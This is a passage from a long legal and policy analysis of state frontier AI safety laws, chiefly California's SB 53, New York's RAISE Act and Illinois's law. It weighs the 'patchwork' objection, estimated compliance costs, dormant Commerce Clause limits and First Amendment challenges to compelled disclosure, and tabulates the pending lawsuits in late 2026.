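3. Obeying all of them will cost a company much more than obeying one.
4. The extra cost will slow innovation, or favor large companies that can absorb it.
5. Only Congress can prevent this, by preempting state law.

They conclude that Congress should do so.

### Who makes the argument

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry trade group, warned that with both California and New York regulating, companies "may face a medley of compliance burdens" (*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*, 2025).

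Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a market-oriented think tank, expected AI rules to cost billions of dollars across the economy and worried that smaller innovators would bear a disproportionate share (*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, 2025).

As a remedy, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought a federal framework that would limit "regulatory fragmentation" and excessive state laws, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, CSIS reports.

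People can accept this argument and still approve of what SB 53 requires. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Three laws among more than a thousand bills

States introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by Dunne's count. Six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, a growing number were doing so, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

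MultiState, which tracks state legislation, finds only a handful of bills on frontier models each session among thousands of AI bills. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws, and Michigan and Massachusetts have considered bills.

The rest cover subjects such as chatbots, deepfakes and automated decisions about jobs or loans. Frontier developers must also obey some of these laws, because they sell chatbots. If Congress displaced SB 53 and the two similar laws, all the others would remain. The figure of 1,200 bills therefore justifies looking at state AI law in general, but it is a poor reason to single out the frontier laws.

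### How the three laws differ

In October 2025, CCIA listed the main conflicts between the California and New York laws. New York removed several of them in March 2026 when it adopted most of California's text. The gap in maximum penalties shrank to $2 million, and the difference in reporting deadlines did not change.

The table compares the laws as enacted, using the California Legislature's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

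| Provision | California | New York | Illinois | Can a developer meet all three at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Same, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research exempt | Same thresholds as California | Yes |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | California's wording, from 2028 | Yes, with one detailed document |
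| Report on a new model | Published by release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Yes, with one document |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes, with one text sent to each state |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a fee | Every year, plus a fee | No, two separate filings |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 | Needed only for Illinois |
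| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Penalties can add up |
| Regulator | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | No, three agencies |

In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck (2026) thinks the change from "approaches" to "handles" may make no practical difference, though it might be a sign that New York expects more detail about how a company carries out its plans. A developer that writes its framework for New York should satisfy the other two states.

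Registration does require separate paperwork. New York and Illinois both require a large developer to name its owners, three contacts and its offices in the state. They also charge each company a share of the program's running costs. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without a current filing. This differs from a license because neither state can refuse a filing on the grounds that it thinks a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

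Penalties for other violations could add up across states. From 2028, a developer that broke a promise in its framework might owe up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or $3 million in total. The total for a later violation could reach $7 million. A defender of state laws might welcome this, since $1 million alone does little to deter a large company.

States could also come to apply the laws differently even if the wording stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues point out that California has not yet settled how detailed a framework must be. A California official might accept a framework that a New York official considers too thin, and the three attorneys general could each interpret an ambiguous promise differently. New York's office can also write regulations and consider adding reporting or publication duties, so it could create new differences without another vote in the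 legislature.

### What compliance costs

No published estimate seems to cover the work of complying with the three frontier laws. The closest comparison is a reporting rule that the federal Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed under President Biden. It would have made companies with advanced models or large computing clusters report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that this would take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each.

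Three trade groups, including CCIA, said this estimate was far too low. Rinehart asked three AI models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours compliance would take in the first year. The table converts hours to dollars at $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers in a separate study of privacy rules. The last column compares the cost with $500 million, the revenue at which the main duties begin.

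| Estimate for the BIS rule | Hours per company | Cost per company | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | $28,000 | 0.006% |
| BIS | 333 | $34,000 | 0.007% |
| Grok | 380 | $38,000 | 0.008% |
| Claude | 1,140 | $115,000 | 0.02% |
| Peko Wan, a technology executive | Not given | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | 0.11% to 0.16% |

None of these figures is reliable. The AI models' answers differ by a factor of four, and Rinehart calls such estimates "heroic". Wan runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so she would not have had to comply with the rule. Official estimates have a poor record too. Rinehart cites a federal review that found one agency had underestimated a cost by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated a burden by more than 12 million hours.

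Still, the highest figure gives a rough ceiling on paperwork costs. If each state's law cost $815,500 a year and complying with one saved no work on the others, a developer would pay about $2.4 million a year for all three. That is about 0.5% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, which means it took in $2.4 million about every four minutes.

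The critics' premise, though, concerns the extra cost of obeying many laws rather than one. If c is the cost of obeying one law, n the number of states, and s the share of the work that a company must repeat for each additional state, then:

total cost = c × (1 + (n − 1) × s)

Suppose complying with one state's law costs $815,500 and each additional law adds 20% of that, an invented figure. Three states would then cost $1.1 million, and fifty would cost $8.8 million, or 1.8% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. If the laws had nothing in common, fifty would cost that company $41 million, or 8%, which would be a serious burden. The objection therefore depends on many more states passing laws and on those laws having little in common, and so far neither has happened.

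These figures leave out some costs. The BIS rule did not require audits, and the Illinois audit could cost more than all the paperwork. The figures also exclude the safety tests that companies promise in their frameworks, but they would have to pay for those under a single law too.

CCIA has also published an article whose title refers to a "$600 billion AI abundance dividend" from preempting state laws. Paperwork for three frontier laws could account for very little of that. If the five companies that SB 53 was known to cover when Newsom signed it each spent $2.4 million a year, the total would be about $12 million a year.

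### Innovation and smaller companies

A patchwork of state laws usually favors big companies because fixed compliance costs are harder on small ones. The frontier laws mostly avoid this problem by applying their expensive duties only to developers with over $500 million in revenue.

CCIA, like many businesses, objects to these size-based thresholds. But a law without them would put more of the cost on small companies, so the objection is hard to reconcile with a warning about stifled innovation.

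The premise is much stronger for other AI laws. Rinehart's figure of billions comes from California privacy rules that could apply to 52,326 businesses. The risk assessment rule alone would cost each business an estimated $6,768 in the first year, or $354 million in total if all of them had to comply. If ten states each required a different assessment, a small business selling nationwide might struggle. The case for a single national rule is therefore stronger for ordinary business uses of AI than for frontier models, even though frontier models are more dangerous.

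KPMG notes that few companies meet the frontier laws' thresholds today but that the number could rise quickly by 2030.

### Can states agree without Congress?

New York showed that states can remove most of their differences without Congress. Andrews reported that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's law, she said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Politics has also limited these differences. CSIS found that the most demanding frontier bills failed and the modest ones, which resembled what companies already did, became law.

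However, states do not have to stay aligned. Michigan's bill would cover developers based on what they spend on computing power, regardless of revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a rival to the bill that passed there, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety documents. A developer could have met the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's rules instead.

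California may be the first state to depart from the common definitions. Under AB 1, as Mowshowitz reads it, a company with $300 million in revenue that spent $150 million a year on frontier research and trained a model using 5 × 10^25 operations would have the full set of duties in California but none in New York or Illinois.

### Federal standards that count as compliance

All three laws let a developer satisfy some state duties by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the process. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's rules or stricter. The developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats the developer as complying with those duties for as long as it does so. If the developer breaks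 the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

California and New York let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's rules only for incident reports. New York also requires a copy of each report the developer sends to federal authorities. Illinois allows the substitution for the rest of its law as well, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's. A federal rule without audits could therefore replace incident reports to California and New York without changing developers' obligations in Illinois.

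Congress has not passed a law that would qualify, but a federal agency might not need one, because guidance documents also count. Under all three laws, the guidance only has to state a standard, not impose it.

None of the three states accepts compliance with another state's law as compliance with its own. If New York accepted an Illinois registration, developers could drop one of the few filings they now have to duplicate. States could also share what they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

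SB 53 avoids some conflicts because it does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### When obeying the strictest rule fails

A company facing several rules can often follow the strictest one everywhere. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. This works whenever the rules differ only in how strict they are.

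A developer cannot obey two states' laws when one requires what the other forbids. SB 53 avoids one such conflict by letting a developer redact its published documents to comply with any other state's law. If Texas banned the publication of certain test results, a developer could redact them and obey both states.

But SB 53 also requires the developer to keep the unredacted version for five years, and it makes no exception for other states' laws. Suppose Texas decided that detailed results of biological weapons tests were too dangerous to keep, and ordered any developer selling there to destroy all copies within a year. A developer that had redacted such results from a published report would break Texas law by keeping them and California law by deleting them. Neither rule is stricter, because each is meant to prevent a different danger. The New York and Illinois laws create no such conflict.

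### California's ban on local rules

SB 53 prevents a patchwork within California by overriding any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, while New York's law does not address whether local governments may regulate them.

California has 58 counties and more than 480 cities. Without this provision, San Francisco could write one set of rules for OpenAI and Mountain View another for Google. The legislature evidently preferred one statewide rule to local experiments, and a critic can fairly ask why the same reasoning doesn't favor one national rule over separate state rules.

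California may legally overrule San Francisco because cities get their powers from the state. States do not get their powers from Congress, but this legal difference does not show that fifty sets of rules are better than one.

A better answer is that California replaced local rules with a rule of its own. By the same reasoning, Congress would be justified in replacing SB 53 with a national law that served the same purpose, but not in banning state laws without replacing them. California's provision is also narrow, so a federal law modeled on it would leave in place state rules on chatbots, privacy and hiring.

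Newsom has accepted much of this objection. According to ETCentric's *California Enacts an AI Law Focused on Frontier Model Safety*, he said that if federal standards arrive, the legislature should "ensure alignment" with them while keeping SB 53's "high bar". The uniformity argument therefore counts against the state, but it supports only a federal law at least as strong as California's.

### Patchworks of direct control

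The patchwork objection is weak against today's frontier laws. There are three, they share most of their text, and the paperwork probably costs covered companies well under 1% of revenue. The Illinois audit is the main uncertainty. The objection would be much stronger if states began to control what developers may train and release.

The recommendations Newsom released in November 2026 would move California in that direction. In *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, Rubio-Licht (2026) quotes him presenting them as an example to the country. If other states adopted the template but set their own standards, a developer might have to repeat expensive tests in each state, and no single document would satisfy them all.

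Identical laws would not solve the problem either, because officials would have to use their judgment. Suppose several states could each block a release, and each had a 10% chance of blocking any given model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would block it is:

1 − 0.9^n

If each state with direct control over AI models had an independent 10% chance of blocking a given model, the chance that at least one would block it would be 10% with one state, 27% with three, and 65% with ten. In practice, states would often worry about the same models, so the real increase would be smaller. Each additional state would still add some risk of a block under direct control, but under disclosure laws with the same text, it would mostly require the developer to file another copy of a report.

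If one state blocked sales of a model, the developer could withdraw it from that state alone. A limit on training would affect customers in every state, because the developer trains one model for everyone. If California capped the computing power for a training run and Texas did not, a San Francisco lab would have to follow California's cap, and its customers in Texas would get the smaller model too. Californian officials would then have made a decision for the whole country, which would matter much more than compliance costs.

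## Constitutional limits on a state's reach

The Constitution limits a state's power to make decisions for the rest of the country. It also limits what a state may force a company to say, and this second limit matters more for SB 53 because the law mostly requires companies to write things down.

Companies that want to fight California's AI rules in court have two main objections: that the state is regulating conduct outside its borders, and that forced disclosure violates their freedom of speech. A 2023 Supreme Court decision made it much harder to win on the territorial objection. The speech objection is the greater threat to SB 53, and in late 2026 a federal appeals court was considering a version of it.

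### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

The core rule of the dormant Commerce Clause is that a state may almost never favor its own businesses over competitors from elsewhere. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey law that barred most out-of-state garbage from the state's private landfills.

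A law that treats everyone alike must still pass a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which it stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona wanted buyers to know that the high-quality melons were from Arizona, so it ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of trucking them 31 miles to its packing plant in California. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000 to comply, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor.

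Challengers also used to rely on a third rule, extraterritoriality, which supposedly barred a state from controlling commerce beyond its borders. The rule came mainly from cases about prices. In 1989 the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that required beer companies to promise that their Connecticut prices were no higher than in neighboring states. The opinion included broad language about laws with the "practical effect" of controlling conduct elsewhere, and companies began to cite it against many other kinds of state law.

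### The pork case

The Supreme Court reconsidered that language in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, bans in-state sales of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around. The producers told the Court that Californians eat 13% of the country's pork but raise hardly any pigs, so farmers in other states would bear almost all the cost. They alleged that compliance would raise a farm's production costs by 9.2%.

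The producers conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* explains, they argued instead for an "almost per se" ban on laws that control commerce outside a state, with the fallback argument that Proposition 12 failed the *Pike* test.

All nine justices rejected the "almost per se" rule, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, read the price cases as being about discrimination. He pointed out that many ordinary state laws, including tax and environmental laws, affect people elsewhere, and that the producers' rule would endanger those laws.

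The *Pike* claim also failed, but only by five votes to four, and no majority agreed on the reason. The table shows how the justices divided.

| Justices | Did the producers describe a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Can judges weigh such a burden against a moral benefit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Claim fails |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Claim fails |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Claim fails |
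| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Lower court should reconsider |

Six justices thought judges could do this kind of balancing, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden, but only four held both views. A challenger with stronger evidence of harm to interstate commerce could still win under *Pike*.

*Ross* left other questions open too. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that laws like Proposition 12 might violate other parts of the Constitution, such as the clause that requires states to respect one another's laws. Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023) says the justices' divided reasoning made it hard to predict whether a state could, for instance, ban goods made by union workers.

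Most importantly for AI, the majority did not approve laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside a state. It left aside an older case, *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which four justices had objected to an Illinois law on company takeovers because it could apply to deals between people with no connection to Illinois. Such a law may exceed a state's territorial authority whether or not it violates the Commerce Clause.

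### SB 53 under each test

SB 53 easily passes the discrimination test. It treats developers alike wherever they are, and the five companies known to fall under it when Newsom signed it were all based in the Bay Area. A state usually discriminates by shifting costs to outsiders, but most of the costs of SB 53 fall on California companies.

A *Pike* challenge would almost certainly fail as well. The paperwork probably costs covered companies well under 1% of their revenue. The pork producers alleged a much heavier burden and still lost. Judges weigh a law's benefits only if its burden is substantial, so opponents would have to show such a burden before a court would consider whether the benefits of disclosure are speculative.

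The territorial objection is weaker against the law's core provisions than against its peripheral ones. Readers in Texas can see the framework a San Francisco company posts online, but that is a side effect of regulating a company in California. In the litigation over the state's climate disclosure laws, the trial judge dismissed the claim of extraterritorial regulation early on (Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law*).

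Read literally, SB 53 covers even a lab in Texas or China with no ties to California, the situation that troubled the justices in *Edgar*. Such a lab would have a strong defense, but it probably could not get the whole law struck down. California courts presume that state statutes do not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it, so they could read SB 53 more narrowly.

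### An order to halt training in another state

Suppose Cal OES had the power to suspend training, as AB 1 proposes, and ordered a San Francisco lab to stop a training run in its Texas data center.

California's best argument would be that it was regulating a California company. The lab's managers and engineers could stop the run from San Francisco, and a catastrophe could harm Californians wherever the computers were. *Ross* also helps California, because the order's practical effects in Texas would no longer be enough to invalidate it.

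The lab's best argument would come from *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. State law required Californians who resold art to pay the artist 5% of the price, even if they sold it in New York. The court struck down the requirement for sales outside the state, even though the sellers lived in California. The lab could compare its training run to a sale in New York. But the law isn't settled, and the state could reply that the court relied on the broad reading of the price cases that *Ross* later rejected.

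A halt would also face a much more serious *Pike* challenge than SB 53 would, because it might leave expensive computers idle and deprive customers in every state of a model. Whether that burden was excessive would depend on the state's evidence. If tests showed that the unfinished model had already broken into outside systems, a judge could easily conclude that the benefit justified the burden. A general fear of larger models would be much weaker support.

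California would almost certainly exceed its power if it ordered a lab with no presence in the state to halt training in Texas. It would have a stronger legal case for banning the sale in California of any model whose developer had ignored a safety rule. Such a ban would resemble Proposition 12, which regulates what pork people may sell in the state but leaves farmers free to sell other pork elsewhere.

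Even a ban on selling noncompliant models in California might leave a developer little choice but to comply. Chief Justice John Roberts was concerned that Proposition 12 effectively required compliance from producers who did not want to sell in California, since the cuts from one pig end up in many states. The American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat* distinguishes a Minnesota clean electricity law because it has no such effect. Frontier models are more like pork in this respect, because customers everywhere share one base model.

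| Test | SB 53 | Order to a San Francisco lab to halt training in Texas | How settled is the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against outsiders | Passes | Passes if the same rule applies to every developer | Settled |
| *Pike* balancing | Almost certainly passes | Depends on the evidence of danger | The test survives, but the justices disagree about how to apply it |
| Direct control of conduct outside the state | Passes for developers with real ties to California | In serious doubt | Open |

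Court orders can raise the same problem. In November 2026, online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). If a judge used one state's law to order such a halt nationwide, the companies could object that the state was regulating beyond its borders. California is also asking a court to impose changes on OpenAI over its allegedly unsafe development and testing. OpenAI could raise a similar objection if those changes applied to computers outside the state.

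### When a state may compel speech

The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak as well as its right to speak. But warning labels, ingredient lists and financial reports are all compelled speech, and courts allow most of them. How closely a judge examines a disclosure rule depends mainly on whether the rule concerns commercial speech and whether it requires companies to state facts or opinions.

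The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. Under this standard, a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a seller's services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The purpose in *Zauderer* was preventing deception, but the Ninth Circuit accepts others, such as public health.

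Other rules on commercial speech usually face intermediate scrutiny. The state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and does not restrict or compel much more speech than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The state then needs a compelling interest and a rule narrowly designed to serve it, and it usually loses.

### Two defeats for California

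California lost *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the leading recent Supreme Court case on compelled disclosure. The case concerned a state law that required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that California offered free or low-cost services, including abortion.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the clinics. The majority held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. It added that California could have advertised its services itself. The law also required unlicensed centers to disclose their status, in as many as 13 languages in some places. The majority found this unduly burdensome even under *Zauderer*, since the state had shown only a hypothetical problem. But it said it was not questioning health and safety warnings or factual disclosures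 about commercial products.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to SB 53. A California law required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and to report twice a year on how they moderated content, including whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The law did not require X to change its policies, and the state defended the reports as simple transparency.

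The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that the reports were not commercial speech because they went beyond the terms on which X offered its service and made the company express views on controversial subjects in categories the state had chosen. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting rules probably failed it. California later settled and agreed not to enforce them. Companies still had to publish their terms of service, but they did not have to describe their policies using the state's categories.

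A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law on children's use of websites. It required businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, plan how to reduce the risk, and give the assessments to the state on request. The court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the assessments were confidential. Confidentiality therefore does not guarantee that SB 53's reports to Cal OES would survive a First Amendment challenge, although those reports concern dangers from a company's own models rather than what people may read or say.

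### The climate disclosure laws

Two California climate laws require different kinds of disclosure, the first of facts and the second of opinions. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with over $500 million in revenue to describe the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about them. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over both laws.

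The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges Ninth Circuit to Block California's Compelled Speech on Climate Disclosures* (2025) supports the challengers, claiming that the laws make companies "unwilling mouthpieces for the State's climate-change agenda." That describes SB 261 better than SB 253. SB 261 requires companies to describe their climate risks, so they have to predict the future and decide which predictions to include. They can report their emissions under SB 253 without taking a position on climate policy.

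In August 2025 a federal trial judge refused to block either law. According to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261*, the judge applied the *Zauderer* standard to SB 253 and intermediate scrutiny to SB 261. On 18 November the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked SB 261 but left SB 253 in force (Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025)). The court did not explain why it treated the laws differently. It looks like a preference for factual disclosures over narrative ones, but FBT Gibbons adds that SB 261's deadline was also much closer.

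At the Ninth Circuit's January 2026 argument on SB 261, the judges again focused on the distinction between standardized facts and a company's judgment (FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*). SB 53 requires companies to disclose both.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data before they release a system to Californians. Unlike SB 53, it has no minimum for company size or computing power. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics the summary must cover, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law has no penalty of its own, though the state could probably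 enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

xAI sued in late 2025, shortly before AB 2013 took effect. Its main claim is that the law compels it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok, and should face strict scrutiny. It also argues that the law is too vague and that revealing trade secrets would amount to the state taking its property without payment. Even a partial list of sources, the company says, could show competitors which data to collect.

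California treats the summaries as factual statements about a product. It argues that they help people compare AI systems and judge where a system's biases might come from. It also argues that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret the company would have to reveal. OpenAI's summary groups the company's data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and information from users, which suggests that a developer can comply without revealing much.

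On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it would probably win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. In its appeal, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

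The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, sided with California. It argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products, because AI companies otherwise control what the public learns about them (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). Popular AI reports that at the argument on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. That is the hardest question for California, because if the public's interest in comparing products justifies any disclosure, the state could make a company publish almost anything it knows.

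If the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to a required list of data sources, which is about as factual as a disclosure can be, California will find it very hard to defend SB 53's duty to discuss catastrophic risk. If xAI loses, SB 53's factual duties will look safe, but a company could still object to the duties that require judgment.

### Facts, policies and opinions in SB 53

The table classifies each of SB 53's disclosure duties by its main content. No court has ruled on any of them.

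| Duty | Class | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic report on a new model, such as its release date and intended uses | Fact | *Zauderer*; very likely valid |
| Statement of how much outside evaluators took part | Fact | *Zauderer*; very likely valid |
| Critical safety incident report | Fact | Lenient review; very likely valid |
| Description of redactions | Fact | *Zauderer*; very likely valid |
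| Frontier AI framework | The developer's own policy | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny; probably valid |
| Justification for changing the framework | The developer's own policy | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny; probably valid |
| Public summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Opinion on a contested risk | Intermediate or strict scrutiny; uncertain |
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Opinion on a contested risk | Intermediate or strict scrutiny; uncertain |

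Some duties fall into more than one class. An incident report has to explain why the event qualifies, and a risk assessment may contain test results, which are facts. A framework has to discuss catastrophic danger, but in terms the developer chooses.

The summaries of internal risks raise an especially difficult First Amendment question. California clearly has territorial authority over a San Francisco lab, but a lab that keeps a model for its own research isn't selling it, so a report about the model is hard to describe as commercial speech. California could compare the report to the safety records that factories must give inspectors, which courts rarely treat as a First Amendment problem, but *NetChoice* weakens that comparison.

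SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk restricts speech rather than compelling it. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a developer that lied to customers about its safeguards would have little defense. But if its chief executive wrote in a newspaper that fears of AI were exaggerated, the First Amendment would strongly protect that as political opinion, and the attorney general would be unwise to sue over it.

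### The arguments over risk assessments

A challenger would do best to focus on the risk assessments and rely on *X Corp.* California chose the subject, defined "catastrophic risk" and required companies to write about it. The challenger could argue that whether AI could kill large numbers of people is a serious political dispute, and that a company that considers the idea science fiction should not have to publish a document that treats it as a normal business risk. The Ninth Circuit has held that strict scrutiny applies when a state makes a company give noncommercial opinions on controversial subjects, but it has not decided whether a developer's assessment of its own product is that kind of opinion.

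California's best reply is that SB 53 requires companies to disclose information about their own products and conduct. In *X Corp.* the state tried to make a company give its views on other people's speech, and in *NIFLA* it tried to make clinics promote services they opposed. Under SB 53, a developer writes in its own words, has to summarize only the assessments it has made, and may conclude that its model poses no catastrophic risk. The Ninth Circuit also held, in a 2019 case about cell phone radiation notices, that a factual statement is not "controversial" merely because it relates to a controversy.

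States may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product, but courts have not settled how far that principle extends to long documents about a company's policies and predictions, particularly when the company publishes them outside its advertising.

If a judge applied a stricter standard, California would have a better case than it had in *NIFLA*. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and the state cannot publish the information itself because only the developer has it. The weak point would be tailoring, since a challenger could argue that confidential reports to Cal OES would protect the public without forcing a company to publish anything. The state would answer that researchers, journalists and employees can catch failures that a small agency would miss, and the public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports that answer.

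SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a trade-secret challenge because it lets developers redact trade secrets. A successful free-speech challenge would probably strike down only the duty it targeted. If a court struck down the risk summary requirement, for example, developers would still have to publish and follow a framework.

### Where the lawsuits stood in late 2026

| Case | Law | Latest reported position |
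|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. Bonta* | California's AB 2013 | The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the trial court has paused its proceedings. |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* | California's climate disclosure laws | The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 9 January 2026, with SB 261 blocked and SB 253 in force. |
| *xAI v. Weiser* | Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | The suit was still open in October 2026, after Colorado had replaced the law. |
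| *xAI v. Ellison* | Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images | A judge refused to block the law on 4 September 2026, and xAI appealed. |

Of the AI cases, only Colorado's raises both main objections. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, claiming violations of free speech, the dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026)). It argued that the state's rules against algorithmic discrimination would force it to change its models' answers to fit official views. The federal government joined the suit two weeks later. Its complaint argued mainly that the law was a form of illegal discrimination, and did not mention effects on interstate commerce (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

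On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado. The legislature then replaced the law with a milder one, SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that this could make some or all of the claims moot, leaving a court nothing to decide on them. But according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, xAI and the Justice Department would probably challenge the new law too. Colorado's attorney general scheduled a 26 October hearing on rules to implement the new law, with enforcement still suspended (Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The case has therefore led to political change but not to a decision on how far a state may regulate AI.

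Minnesota's case has not settled much either. The state's law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI claims that the law restricts too much speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge denied an injunction mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing and had not shown irreparable harm. The Justice Department had filed in support of xAI in this case too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

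States have lost some cases over AI outright. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts, and the other because it violated the First Amendment. Those laws restricted what people could publish, so the rulings offer little guidance on laws that require disclosure.

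The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, but no federal suit against California over its AI laws was publicly known by early December. No one appears to have challenged SB 53 in court either. Even xAI, which has sued three states over AI laws, published a framework under SB 53. A company has less reason to fight a law that lets it write its own promises and redact its secrets than one that might help competitors copy its training data. A court may not rule on SB 53's constitutionality until the attorney general seeks a penalty and the developer raises these objections in its defense.

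## The argument that Washington should decide

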